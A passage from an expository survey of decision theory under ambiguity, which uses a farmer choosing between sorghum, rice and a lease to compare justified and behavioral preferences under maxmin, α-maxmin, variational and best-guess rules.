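For Mandler, the evidence for a gap is a difference between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up. Under the status quo rule, the farmer would swap a constant act for sorghum only if the constant act were worth at most 3. Once she had sorghum, she would give it up only for a constant act worth at least 7. A farmer who was sure that p = 0.5 would use a cut-off of 5 in both directions.

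Behavioral economists usually explain such differences by letting preferences change with what a person owns. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats one person with different possessions as several agents, which makes many claims about preferences untestable and leaves no way to tell whether a decision made the person better or worse off. *Choices without preferences*, a 2025 article in *Psychological Review*, also argues for an explanation based on incomplete preferences. It separates evaluating options from implementing those evaluations, and attributes the reluctance to trade to conservatism in implementation rather than a stronger dislike of losses in evaluation.

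A difference between buying and selling prices fits both explanations, so it does not prove that the farmer has a gap. Better forecasts might help tell them apart. If her range of priors narrowed to between 0.45 and 0.55, her cut-offs for sorghum under the status quo rule would move from 3 and 7 to 4.5 and 5.5. It is less clear why better forecasts would similarly shrink a general reluctance to part with possessions.

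Mandler also argues that gaps are common. Two friends, Jamie and Pat, are choosing a film, and each claims to be indifferent and asks the other to decide. If preferences are continuous and more of a good is always better, exact indifference should be rare, yet people often claim it. Mandler concludes that Jamie and Pat probably cannot rank the films. But Jamie may instead have a slight preference that is not worth an argument, so the conversation is only weak evidence of a gap.

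Nehring (2009), in *Imprecise probabilistic beliefs as a context for decision-making under ambiguity*, locates the gap in beliefs about events. The paper starts with an incomplete ranking of events by likelihood and uses a compatibility axiom to connect it to preferences over acts. The farmer could judge a dry summer more likely than drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls if 20 are red, and less likely if 80 are red, but have no judgment if 50 are red. Her answers to questions about such draws would be direct evidence of a gap, though an economist who accepts only choices as evidence would not count them.

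According to Gilboa and colleagues' summary, Nehring also suggests that context can determine how an incomplete relation is completed. A farmer might act on her worst forecast when missing a loan payment would mean losing the farm, and on a middling one when she is experimenting with a spare plot. If her choice between two crops changes with the context while her information and the value of each outcome stay the same, the pair is probably a gap in her justified preference. Her choice between sorghum with and without the subsidy should never change, because every admissible prior ranks those two the same way.

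On this view, inconsistency is less of a problem than the objection assumes. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) argues that a rational person facing ambiguity aims for robust choices, that robustness depends on context, and that such choices may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. Aversion to ambiguity emerges when those conditions are imposed anyway. If so, having to choose does not by itself give a person a single behavioral preference for all contexts, and requiring one is a substantive demand.

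### Choices that a person would pay to revise

The claim that a gap means nothing also assumes that every available choice is final. Kopylov (2009), in *Choice deferral and ambiguity aversion*, describes someone who can sometimes defer a choice. She is willing to choose f over g now, instead of deferring, exactly when f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every prior in a set. This condition is the unanimity rule, but Kopylov interprets the set as the beliefs she might hold later.

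On this reading, a ranking is justified if the decision maker would not want to revise it before the uncertainty is resolved. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2021), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, point out that an experimenter could in principle elicit such rankings by charging a small fee for the option to revise a choice, as Danan and Ziegelmeyer did in a 2006 laboratory study.

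Suppose the farmer orders her seed in March, when she would act on p = 0.5. By late April her belief will be either 0.3 or 0.7, and she thinks the two equally likely. Either crop is worth 5 to her if she cannot change the order. If she can, she will plant rice at 0.3 and sorghum at 0.7, and expect 7 either way. The right to change her order is therefore worth 2. A right to switch from subsidised to unsubsidised sorghum would be worth nothing, because she would never use it.

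The same calculation shows a weakness in this evidence. It used a single prior in March, so even a farmer with complete preferences would pay for the right to revise if she expected better information. *Confidence as a Source of Deferral* (2018) calls such reasons for waiting extrinsic, because they depend on something beyond the decision at hand, such as what the person will know later. Being unsure what to choose is an intrinsic reason. To show a gap in the intrinsic sense, the experimenter would have to find people who pay to postpone a choice when no new information is coming and waiting has no other advantage.

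A defender of revealed preference can also reply that buying the right to revise is itself a choice. If we add "order rice with the right to switch" to the list of options, the farmer's behavior seems to be complete again over the longer list. But an observer would still need to explain why she pays for this right when she chooses between rice and sorghum and not when she is offered the subsidy. The range of beliefs she might come to hold explains the difference. The gap therefore helps explain her behavior, even though she makes every choice.

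### Picking and completing

A person whose preference has gaps can act in two ways. She can pick, which means taking any available option that no other available option beats, or she can complete her preference, which means adopting one ranking of all options and following it every time. If she picks, she acts on each occasion without adopting a ranking, so her choices may not be consistent with any single ranking.

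Suppose the farmer has a contract for subsidised sorghum, (11, 1), and a dealer offers to exchange it for a contract to grow rice, (0, 10). Neither contract beats the other, so she may pick either one and can accept the trade. The dealer then offers plain sorghum, (10, 0), for the rice contract. Again neither beats the other, so she may accept. She has gone from (11, 1) to (10, 0), losing 1 whether the summer is dry or wet.

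This is a version of a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the standard victim prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and ends up paying for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance which decisions she would face. Her preferences lead her to make each trade, whereas the farmer's gaps left her free to refuse either of hers. The loop therefore counts against careless picking, and it counts against gaps only if everyone who has them must pick carelessly.

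Tossing a coin is one careless way to pick. If the farmer accepts each of the dealer's offers with probability one half, she has a 1 in 4 chance of making both trades. *Randomization vs. selection* proves more generally that systematic randomisation between options a person cannot compare may lead to a chain of decisions that loses money, and that she can avoid the losses by deliberately selecting one of the options. Randomising is harmless when she is indifferent, because the subsidy would then lead her to refuse the first trade without tossing a coin.

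The maxmin rule also stops the loop at the first trade, because subsidised sorghum scores 4 and rice scores 3. The farmer might accept the second trade, since rice and plain sorghum both score 3, but she would never have the rice to offer. Any complete and transitive ranking that puts subsidised sorghum strictly above plain sorghum also prevents the loop. To complete it, she would have to rank rice at least as high as subsidised sorghum, and plain sorghum at least as high as rice. Plain sorghum would then rank at least as high as subsidised sorghum, which contradicts her ranking.

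She can also defend herself without completing her preference. Under the status quo rule she refuses both trades, and under a rule that takes into account which options she has given up, she could refuse the second. But the status quo rule can hurt her if the dealer reverses the order of the offers. Suppose she starts with plain sorghum and can exchange it for rice, then the rice for subsidised sorghum. If she considers each offer on its own, she refuses the first and misses a gain of 1 in either weather.

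*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls an agent unexploitable if nobody can force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts sure losses or forgoes sure gains. The status quo rule makes the farmer unexploitable, as Mandler says, but not opportunistic when she considers one trade at a time. Under the article's own choice rule, the agent compares whole plans. If the farmer knows both offers in advance, she can see that making both trades ends with subsidised sorghum, which is justifiably better than keeping what she has. She can therefore follow that plan without deciding whether rice is better than sorghum.

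### The price of a complete ranking

The maxmin rule protects the farmer, but in doing so it hides the gap between the two crops. They tie, and a subsidy of even 0.01 on either one decides which she plants. An indifferent person behaves the same way in Savage's test, so an observer who saw only these choices would conclude that she considers the crops equally good.

Mandler's evidence also disappears. The decision maker would exchange a constant act worth up to 3 for sorghum, and would give up sorghum for a constant act worth 3 or more, so both cut-offs are 3. If she acted on the single prior 0.5 instead, both would be 5, and any subsidy would again break the tie between the crops.

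The farmer may have good reasons to behave this way. *Choices without preferences* calls one such policy coherently arbitrary, meaning that a person's valuations start from an arbitrary point but she applies them consistently. The more consistently she applies them, the less her choices show which rankings she could defend. Under the maxmin rule, the farmer's choices still provide some evidence, because she prefers an equal mixture of the crops, worth 5 for certain, to either crop alone. If she acts on a single prior, her choices no longer provide this evidence.

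### What a gap can and cannot do

A gap can still matter to other people after the farmer has completed her preference. Suppose the government replaces her lease with a sorghum contract. Her behavioral preference ranks the lease higher, so an official might conclude that the change harmed her and the government owes her compensation. Her justified preference supports only the weaker claim that nobody can show the new contract is at least as good. Mandler raises this as a general problem for economic policy. People who choose the safe option, or stay with what they have, may not think it is better than the alternatives, so their choices are a poor guide to how much compensation they need.

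She can also use it to identify which disagreements with her neighbour she cannot settle by argument and, if she can wait, which decisions may be worth postponing.

New information can close a gap. If better forecasts narrow the range to 0.6 to 0.7, sorghum is worth between 6 and 7 and rice between 3 and 4, so she can now justify planting sorghum. Someone who knew only that her behavioral preference ranked the two crops equally could not have predicted this, because different beliefs could produce the same tie at 3. How much the gap affects her later choices depends on how she completes her preference. If she returns to the full set of priors whenever news arrives, the gap can keep affecting what she chooses. If she chose a single prior at the start and only updates that one, her later choices will not depend on the rest of the set.

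However, a gap does not determine what she plants, and a small bonus can still determine her choice. Suppose a seed company offers a subsidy of 1 on sorghum and assumes this will not affect her choice, because she has no justified preference between rice and sorghum with or without the subsidy. If she follows the maxmin rule, she will plant sorghum. If she acts on the prior 0.3, she will plant rice despite the subsidy, but only because her behavior already favours rice by 7 to 3. A complete and transitive ranking that puts subsidised sorghum strictly above plain sorghum cannot treat rice as equal to both.

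## Recovering the justified preference from choices alone

A maxmin farmer's preference for an equal mixture of the two crops gives an observer some evidence of her gaps. *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci 2002; journal version 2004) turned this kind of evidence into a general method. The method starts with only a complete behavioral preference and extracts an incomplete relation with the same structure as a justified preference. Whether that relation is the person's justified preference depends on how she filled her gaps.

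### The mixing test

Hedging can upset a ranking that depends on vague odds. If the farmer ranks f above g, and still does so after an observer mixes both with any third act in any proportion, then hedging played no part in her ranking. In that case f is unambiguously at least as good as g, written f ≿_U g. The exact condition is:

λf + (1 − λ)h ≿_B λg + (1 − λ)h, for every act h and every λ with 0 < λ ≤ 1

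The farmer who follows the maxmin rule with priors from 0.3 to 0.7 ranks the lease above sorghum, but mixing each half and half with rice reverses her ranking, so the lease is not unambiguously better. Sorghum isn't either, because she ranks it below the lease when neither is mixed with rice (λ = 1). The derived relation therefore leaves the pair unranked, just as her justified preference does.

Sorghum has a lowest expected utility of 3, so it ranks above a constant act worth 2. It still ranks higher after both are mixed with rice, 5 to 2.5. The same ranking holds for any other third act. Sorghum is worth at least 3 under every prior, so its mixture is worth at least λ more than the constant act's mixture under every prior, and the mixture's lowest expected utility is therefore also higher by at least λ.

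Ghirardato and colleagues assume the basic conditions, completeness, and independence for constant mixtures, but not uncertainty aversion, so the test also works for people who like to gamble on vague odds. A farmer who scored each act by its highest expected utility would rank sorghum above the lease, 7 to 4. After mixing each with rice, she would rank the lease mixture higher, 5.5 to 5. Her reversal is in the opposite direction, but it shows the same gap.

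### The largest part that obeys independence

The derived relation is part of the behavioral preference, because the test includes comparing the two acts unmixed. It also satisfies independence. Suppose f ≿_U g, and an observer mixes each with h, giving f and g weight α. To test the new pair, the observer mixes both acts in it with some act w, giving them weight β. This is the same as mixing f and g once, each with weight αβ, with the same blend of h and w. The original test covered that blend, so the derived relation ranks the new pair the same way as f and g.

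The mixing test picks out the largest part of the behavioral preference that satisfies independence. If any part that satisfies independence ranks f at least as high as g, it also ranks every mixture of f with a third act at least as high as the same mixture of g. The farmer's choices include all these rankings, so the pair passes the mixing test. Nehring had already proposed, in a 1996 talk, using this largest part to model the ambiguity a person perceives. Ghirardato and colleagues prefer to define it by the mixing test, which is closer to the idea of hedging.

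The derived relation inherits the other conditions from the farmer's behavior. If f's outcome is at least as good as g's in every state, the same holds for their mixtures with h, so she ranks f's mixture at least as high as g's. By the same reasoning, the derived relation is complete for constant acts. It is also transitive and continuous, because her behavior has these properties for each choice of h and λ. The derived relation thus meets every condition for a justified preference in Gilboa and colleagues' Theorem 1, so the unanimity rule describes it with a unique prior set, C_U.

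Ghirardato and colleagues interpret C_U as the ambiguity the person perceives. They say "perceives" because the set is subjective, so two farmers who read the same forecasts may have different sets. A larger set means fewer unambiguous rankings.

### Reading the priors off a maxmin farmer's choices

For a maxmin agent, C_U equals C. The comparison between the lease and sorghum shows why. Sorghum does better than the lease at p = 0.7, where rice has its worst case. Mixing enough rice into both moves the lease mixture's worst case to 0.7, where the sorghum mixture does better. Whenever the farmer's ranking of two acts fails under some prior in C, an observer can find a third act that reverses the ranking when mixed into both.

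The observer can find the endpoints of her range of priors by testing sorghum against constant acts. Sorghum passes against any constant act worth up to 3, and any constant act worth 7 or more passes against sorghum. When the constant act is worth between 3 and 7, neither passes against the other. Since sorghum is worth 10p, her priors must run from 0.3 to 0.7. From her plain choices between sorghum and constant acts, the observer would have learned only the lower value, 3.

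One reversal is enough to fail the test, but no finite number of choices can prove that a ranking passes, because there are infinitely many third acts. A quicker method uses derivatives, measuring how fast an act's constant equivalent rises as its dry-summer utility increases. For the maxmin farmer, this rate is 0.3 for acts that do better in a dry summer and 0.7 for acts that do better in a wet one. With a single prior p, the rate would be p for every act. Ghirardato and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states, the priors found this way and their weighted averages make up C_U.

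They also show that a person's score for an act always lies between its lowest and highest expected utility over C_U. A maxmin agent's score is always at the bottom of that range, so they conclude that the maxmin rule represents extreme aversion to ambiguity, contrary to what some people believe. This conclusion assumes that C_U represents all the ambiguity the person perceives, which her choices cannot establish.

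### Gaps that leave no trace

Suppose the farmer completes her justified preference by acting on p = 0.5. She then values subsidised sorghum at 6 and rice at 5. If an observer mixes each half and half with the same third act, the sorghum mixture is still worth 0.5 more, whatever that act is. By this test, subsidised sorghum is therefore unambiguously better than rice, although she could not defend that ranking.

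The same happens with every other pair. Her behavior already satisfies independence, so the largest part of it that satisfies independence is all of it, and C_U contains only the prior 0.5. Ghirardato and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a person who notices ambiguity and disregards it from one who perceives none. They do not consider this a serious problem because they want to model the ambiguity that shows up in behavior, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know which of the farmer's rankings she could defend.

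If Consistency holds, every ranking the farmer can justify passes the test, because her justified preference is a part of behavior that satisfies independence and so lies inside the largest such part. In terms of priors, C_U is contained in C_J. A ranking that passes may still not be justifiable, but if a pair fails in both directions, as the lease and sorghum do for the maxmin farmer, it must be a gap in her justified preference.

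But real people often violate independence even when they know the odds. Ghirardato and colleagues attribute every violation to ambiguity, and they accept that this makes C_U too large for such people. The farmer's choice of the equal mixture of crops, for example, may not reflect a gap, because the mixture is worth 5 for certain and the farmer may simply like certainty.

### Different attitudes, identical choices

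The α-maxmin rule ranks acts by a weighted average of their lowest and highest expected utility, with weight α on the lowest. Suppose the farmer uses this rule with α = 0.75 and priors from 0.3 to 0.7. Sorghum then scores 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 7 = 4, which is also its maxmin score with priors from 0.4 to 0.6.

The two rules agree on every other act as well. For an act that does better in a dry summer, the worst prior is 0.3 and the best is 0.7, and their weighted average is 0.4. For an act that does better in a wet summer, the average is 0.6. An observer who applies the mixing test will recover the range from 0.4 to 0.6, which is too narrow. The observer would conclude that sorghum is unambiguously at least as good as a constant act worth 3.5, but the farmer admits a prior under which sorghum is worth only 3.

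Many other combinations fit the same choices:

| α | Prior set | Lowest and highest value of sorghum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 4 and 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 3 and 7 | 4 |
| 0.625 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 1 and 9 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0 to 1 | 0 and 10 | 4 |

We can't distinguish the farmers in the first and last rows by their choices between acts. The first has fairly good forecasts and always acts on the worst one, while the last knows nothing about the weather and gives the worst case only slightly more weight than the best.

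Frick and colleagues work out exactly when this happens. Take two weights α₁ ≤ α₂, both above ½, and two prior sets P₁ and P₂ that each contain more than one prior. They produce the same choices if and only if the utility functions are equivalent and

P₁ = {γp + (1 − γ)q : p and q in P₂}, where γ = (α₁ + α₂ − 1) / (2α₁ − 1)

Because γ is at least 1, the formula gives a point on the line from q through p, either at p or beyond it. For the first two rows of the table, α₁ = 0.75 and α₂ = 1, so γ = 1.5. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, the result is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and swapping p and q gives 0.3. A mirror-image formula applies when both weights are below ½. The choices show whether the weight is above or below ½, but not by how much.

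The expansion has a limit because probabilities cannot be negative. Hartmann (2021), in *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, shows that the weights compatible with a given preference form a closed interval. Except when α = ½, the largest compatible prior set includes a prior that gives some event probability zero. In the table, this happens at α = 0.6, where the set contains every possible prior.

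At α = ½, the farmer's gaps can be undetectable from her choices. With any range centred on 0.5, even one from 0 to 1, she values sorghum at 5 and makes the same choices as someone who is sure that p = 0.5.

These results undermine an early attempt to derive the α-maxmin rule from behavior. Ghirardato and colleagues proposed axioms under which the person applies her weight α to the derived set C_U itself. Eichberger, Grant and colleagues (2011) proved in *The α-MEU model* that when there are finitely many states, an α-maxmin preference satisfies those axioms only if α is 0 or 1.

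The two-state case shows the difficulty. If the farmer's range extends a distance w on each side of its midpoint, the mixing test returns a range that extends |2α − 1| · w on each side. With α = 0.75 and w = 0.2, that distance is 0.1. The two ranges are equal only if α is 0 or 1, or if w is 0, meaning she has a single prior. Eichberger and colleagues also give an example in which the axioms do hold, but its states are all the numbers from 0 to 1.

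### Deriving the justified preference or taking it as given

Gilboa and colleagues use the mixing test in their proof of Theorem 3 to obtain the behavioral set C_B. Under Consistency and Caution, C_B equals C_J, so the derived relation is the same as the justified preference. An observer who knew that the farmer satisfied both axioms could work out her justified preference from her choices.

That observer would have to know about Caution from some other source. If behavior satisfies full independence instead, the derived relation reflects only the one prior the person selected. Gilboa and colleagues suggest using their model, which keeps both preferences, to study how she selects that prior from the set of possible priors.

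An observer who takes the justified preference as given needs more evidence than choices between acts, but perhaps not much more. Frick and colleagues show that the two preferences together determine the prior set and α, unless the justified preference is complete. If α is not ½, the observer needs to know the justified rankings only of acts with at most two different outcomes.

For the farmer in the second row of the table, two questions are enough:

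- What is the best constant act that you can show sorghum to be at least as good as? She answers 3.
- What is the worst constant act that you can show to be at least as good as sorghum? She answers 7.

Her choices show that she treats sorghum as equivalent to a constant act worth 4. Solving 3α + 7(1 − α) = 4 gives α = 0.75. The farmer in the first row would answer 4 and 6, and the same calculation would give α = 1.

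These answers are reports rather than choices, so an economist may distrust them. But they are easier to check than most reports about a person's state of mind, because the farmer says she can prove something and the economist can ask her for the proof.

Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, also take two relations as given. One contains the rankings that the person finds easy or obvious, and may be incomplete. The other contains her choices between pairs of options, and is complete but may be intransitive. They require her choices to include every easy ranking and to be consistent when combined with these rankings. For example, if she chooses x over y, and y is obviously at least as good as z, she must also choose x over z.

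### The rational core of inconsistent choices

The mixing test assumes that behavior is transitive, so it excludes many people whose justified preferences might have the easiest gaps to see. Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018), in *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, extend the test to choices that may form cycles. Their rational core is the largest part of a person's choices that satisfies independence and fits with the rest of her choices in the way Nishimura and Ok require. They interpret it as the rankings she is sure of. Without this fit requirement, there may be no largest transitive part that satisfies independence.

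An observer can find the core in two steps:

1. Keep the ranking of x over y only if she would choose x over everything that she would choose y over, and would choose over y everything that she would choose over x.
2. Apply the mixing test to the rankings that remain.

Suppose two partners run the farm. One uses the maxmin rule with priors from 0.3 to 0.7, and the other is sure that p = 0.2. The observer records a choice whenever either partner would make it. Both partners value the lease at 4, while the maxmin partner values sorghum at 3 and the other values it at 2. Both therefore rank the lease above sorghum, and this ranking survives the first step. In the second step, mixing both options with rice makes the maxmin partner rank the sorghum mixture above the lease mixture, so the ranking is removed. The core is the unanimity rule over the prior 0.2 and all the priors from 0.3 to 0.7. Reversing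 the steps can leave rankings that do not belong to the core.

Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok suggest using the core to judge whether a change makes someone better off when her choices are inconsistent. To support this interpretation, they point out that under mild conditions the core never contains a preference reversal, in which a person chooses one lottery over another but asks a lower price for it. This is weak support, because they also show that no continuous and transitive preference of the usual kind can contain one.

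When choices are already transitive, the core is the relation that the mixing test produces. The core therefore does not recover the gaps in the justified preference of a farmer who acts on p = 0.5.

The procedure is much more informative about a farmer who picks. Suppose her priors run from 0.3 to 0.7 and she is willing to take one act over another whenever at least one prior ranks it at least as high. She would sometimes take rice over subsidised sorghum, but never plain sorghum over subsidised sorghum, so the first step removes the ranking of plain sorghum over rice. The same argument with subsidised rice removes the ranking of rice over plain sorghum, leaving the two unranked again. Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok prove that the core of such a preference is the unanimity rule over the full prior set. Her choices therefore reveal the whole range from 0.3 to 0.7, whereas those of a farmer who consistently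 acts on p = 0.5 reveal only that prior.

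## Completions less cautious than maxmin

Under Consistency, the farmer can value sorghum anywhere from 3 to 7, and adding Caution requires her to value it at 3. Several economists have kept Consistency but replaced Caution with a weaker condition. Under each of their rules, she can value sorghum at 4, the same as the lease, but the rules calculate that value differently and give different values to other acts.

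### Weak Caution and penalties on priors

Under Caution, an act that the farmer cannot prove to be as good as a constant act k never ranks above k. Cerreia-Vioglio lets it rank above k, but only up to a limit that is the same for all such acts.

Weak Caution requires that for every constant act k there is a constant act m such that m ≿_B k and m ≿_B f for every act f for which f ≿_J k does not hold.

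Caution is the special case in which m is k itself. If there were a best outcome, it could serve as m for every k, and the axiom would impose no restriction. Cerreia-Vioglio therefore assumes that outcomes can be arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad.

His Theorem 2 leaves the axioms for the justified preference as they were. The behavioral preference satisfies the basic conditions, completeness and uncertainty aversion, but it needs to satisfy independence only among constant acts. Uncertainty aversion now has to be assumed. These axioms, with Consistency and Weak Caution, hold exactly when there is one prior set C such that the unanimity rule over C describes the justified preference and the person's choices follow the score

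score(f) = min G(EU_p(f), p), with the minimum taken over all p in C

The function G takes an expected utility t under a prior p and adjusts it for how seriously the person takes p. G rises with t. For any fixed t, G is bounded above as p varies over C, and its lowest value is t, so a constant act worth 4 scores 4.

The simplest examples are variational preferences, for which G(t, p) = t + c(p). The penalty c(p) is zero for at least one prior and higher for priors the person finds less plausible. If c(p) is zero for every prior in C, the score is the maxmin score.

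Suppose the farmer's penalty is 25(p − 0.5)² for p between 0.3 and 0.7. Sorghum's score is the lowest value of 10p + 25(p − 0.5)² in that range. The sum is smallest at p = 0.3, where sorghum's expected utility is 3 and the penalty is 1, so sorghum scores 4. She therefore prefers sorghum to a constant act worth 3.5, even though she can't prove that sorghum is at least as good, and this violates Caution.

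She does satisfy Weak Caution. If she can't prove that an act is at least as good as a constant act worth k, its expected utility is below k under some prior in C. The penalty on that prior is at most 1, so the act scores less than k + 1. A constant act worth k + 1 is therefore the lowest that can serve as the common bound. For example, she can't prove that sorghum is at least as good as a constant act worth 3.01, and sorghum scores 4, just below the bound of 4.01.

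If the stakes are multiplied by ten, the act (100, 0) has an expected utility of 30 at p = 0.3. The penalty is still 1, so the act scores 31 rather than 40, and she is indifferent between it and a constant act worth 31. If she mixes each with a constant act worth 0, giving the original acts a weight of 0.1, she gets plain sorghum and a constant act worth 3.1. Independence for constant mixtures would require her to be indifferent between these two as well, but she values sorghum at 4.

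At low stakes the penalty matters more. The act (1, 0) scores 0.49, with the minimum at p = 0.48, so she behaves almost as if she were sure that p = 0.5. At high stakes she behaves almost like a maxmin farmer. This seems sensible for someone who will experiment on a spare plot but not with the whole farm.

This rule requires giving up independence for constant mixtures. Cerreia-Vioglio proves that anyone who keeps that axiom and satisfies Weak Caution must also satisfy Caution. To see why, suppose a farmer keeps the axiom and values sorghum at 4. She then values (6.9, −3.1), which is sorghum with 3.1 taken off in both states, at 0.9. Its expected utility at p = 0.3 is −0.1, so she cannot prove that it is at least as good as a constant act worth 0. She still cannot prove this if the stakes are multiplied by 100 or 1,000, but she then values the act at 90 or 900. Her valuation grows without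 limit as the stakes rise, so no constant act can be an upper bound for all of these acts.

A farmer who applies the maxmin rule to the narrower range from 0.4 to 0.6 also values sorghum at 4. She violates Weak Caution, which requires a farmer's choices to use every prior in C, although they may give some priors less influence. Applying the mixing test to the variational farmer's choices therefore recovers the whole range from 0.3 to 0.7.

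The limit on penalties excludes some uncertainty-averse preferences, but Cerreia-Vioglio shows that preferences within the limit can approximate any of the excluded ones. The approximation caps each act's score at n units above its worst outcome, and it improves as n grows.

### Security, potential and the α-maxmin rule

Frick and colleagues keep independence for constant mixtures and drop uncertainty aversion. Their α-maxmin rule scores an option by a weighted average of its highest and lowest expected utilities over C. The rule goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he proposed in February 1951 that an option be scored by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes when there is too little evidence to assign probabilities.

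Two comparisons with constant acts replace Caution:

- f is more secure than g if f is justifiably at least as good as every constant act that g is justifiably at least as good as.
- f has more potential than g if every constant act that is justifiably at least as good as f is also justifiably at least as good as g.

Under the unanimity rule, f is more secure than g when its lowest expected utility is at least as high as g's, and has more potential than g when its highest expected utility is at least as high as g's. Subsidised sorghum ranges from 4 to 8 and rice from 3 to 7, so subsidised sorghum is more secure than rice and has more potential. The lease is more secure than sorghum but has less potential.

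Security-potential dominance: if f is more secure than g and has more potential than g, then f ≿_B g.

This axiom doesn't imply Caution, but it does imply Consistency, because whenever f is justifiably preferred to g, f is also more secure and has higher potential. Frick and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that this axiom and the 2010 axioms for each preference separately all hold exactly when there is a set C such that the unanimity rule over C describes the justified preference and the α-maxmin rule over C describes behavior.

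We can derive the weighted average from dominance and independence for constant mixtures. By dominance, two acts with the same lowest and highest expected utilities must tie, so an act's score depends only on those two numbers. Every act whose expected utilities range from −1 to 0 therefore has the same score, which we write as −α. Dominance over constant acts puts this score between −1 and 0, so α lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting 7 from sorghum's utility in both states and dividing by 4 gives the act (0.75, −1.75), whose expected utilities range from −1 to 0, so it scores −α. Independence for constant mixtures lets us reverse these steps, so sorghum scores 7 − 4α, or 3α + 7(1 − α), which is 4 when α = 0.75.

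Without that independence axiom, the two numbers still determine the score, but the score need not be a weighted average of them. Frick and colleagues note that an equivalent dominance condition, with weaker axioms for behavior, characterizes a more general rule called ordinal Hurwicz expected utility. Under this rule, a farmer could give the worst case extra weight when it would not cover her loan payment.

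The two preferences together determine both α and C, so α can be compared between people with different evidence. A farmer with α = 0.75 and priors from 0.3 to 0.7 makes the same choices as a maxmin farmer with priors from 0.4 to 0.6. But the act whose expected value ranges from 3 to 7 is (10, 0) for the first farmer, who values it at 4, and (15, −5) for the maxmin farmer, who values it at 3. If each can swap her act for a constant act worth 3.5, only the maxmin farmer accepts. Frick and colleagues call her more security oriented, and prove that ranking people by security orientation always matches ranking them by α.

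Someone with α = 0.75 may still prefer uncertainty in some cases. Suppose an urn contains balls of up to 100 colours in unknown proportions, and a ticket on red pays 1 if a red ball is drawn. The ticket's expected utility ranges from 0 to 1, so it scores 0.25, and she prefers it to a known 1 in 100 chance of the same prize. With only two colours the ticket still scores 0.25, but she prefers a known chance of one half. Frick and colleagues count this mixture of attitudes as a strength, since experiments often find people averse to ambiguity in some cases and attracted to it in others. It is less appealing as advice, because she would value each of 100 tickets, one per colour, at a quarter of the prize, although only one can win and an equal mixture of them all is worth 0.01.

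### A best guess mixed with the worst case

Kopylov gives the farmer a best guess, a prior p₀ in C, and scores each act by

(1 − ε) · EU_p₀(f) + ε · min EU_p(f), with the minimum taken over all p in C

With p₀ = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, sorghum is worth half of 5 plus half of 3, which is 4. Statisticians call this structure ε-contamination. Ellsberg suggested the same formula in 1961 to explain choices between bets on his urns, with 1 − ε as the person's confidence in her best estimate. The rule is equivalent to applying maxmin to a smaller set, formed by moving every prior in C part of the way towards p₀. Here that set runs from 0.4 to 0.6.

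The axiom behind the rule concerns hedging. Kopylov defines the security premium of a mixture as its lowest expected utility minus the weighted average of its components' lowest expected utilities. An equal mixture of sorghum and rice is worth 5 for certain, and each crop alone has a lowest value of 3, so the premium is 2. An equal mixture of the lease and rice has a lowest value of 3.5, which is the average of the lease's 4 and rice's 3, so its premium is 0.

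Cautious Independence requires that if f ≿_B g, then αf + (1 − α)h ≿_B αg + (1 − α)h whenever the first mixture has at least as high a security premium as the second.

The farmer values sorghum and the lease equally, and rice is a better hedge for sorghum than for the lease, so the axiom requires her to rank the sorghum mixture at least as high as the lease mixture. She satisfies this requirement because she values the sorghum mixture at 5 and the lease mixture at 4. The axiom implies independence for constant mixtures and uncertainty aversion. Its condition is defined only in terms of what she can justify, so the axiom can't be applied to her behavior alone.

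In Kopylov's setting, a ranking is justified if the person would not pay to postpone it, but he notes his results also apply to the 2010 interpretation. Cautious Independence, Consistency and the usual conditions imply that behavior follows the formula above and the justified preference follows the unanimity rule over C. If ε is below 1 and C contains more than one prior, the two preferences determine ε and p₀ uniquely.

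An observer can find both numbers with four questions about bets worth 1. Let j be the best constant act that the farmer can show a bet to be as good as, and b the constant act that she treats as equivalent to it when forced to choose. For a bet on a dry summer and for a bet on a wet one, j is 0.3 and b is 0.4. Then

ε = (1 − b(dry) − b(wet)) / (1 − j(dry) − j(wet)) = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5

p₀(dry) = (b(dry) − ε · j(dry)) / (1 − ε) = 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5

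Kopylov warns that small errors can distort these results when ε is close to 1. If the true ε were 0.9, recording b(dry) as 0.33 instead of 0.32 would move the estimate of p₀ from 0.5 to 0.54. He cites an early experiment by Becker and Brownson (1964) that put the average weight on the worst case at 0.768. With that weight, sorghum would score about 3.46 and the farmer would lease.

In the farmer's case this rule and the α-maxmin rule agree on every act, because her best guess of 0.5 is the midpoint of her range. They can disagree when her best guess is not the midpoint. With p₀ = 0.6, sorghum scores 4.5 and rice 3.5 under this rule. Under the α-maxmin rule the crops always tie, because both range from 3 to 7, so she cannot act on a hunch that the summer will be dry. The rules also disagree about the 100 colours. If her best guess gives each colour the same chance, Kopylov's rule with ε =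 0.5 values a ticket at 0.005, so she prefers the known chance of 1 in 100.

| Act | Maxmin | Variational | α-maxmin, α = 0.75 | Best guess 0.5, ε = 0.5 | Best guess 0.6, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Sorghum, (10, 0) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Rice, (0, 10) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| (100, 0) | 30 | 31 | 40 | 40 | 45 |

### Completing with several rules at once

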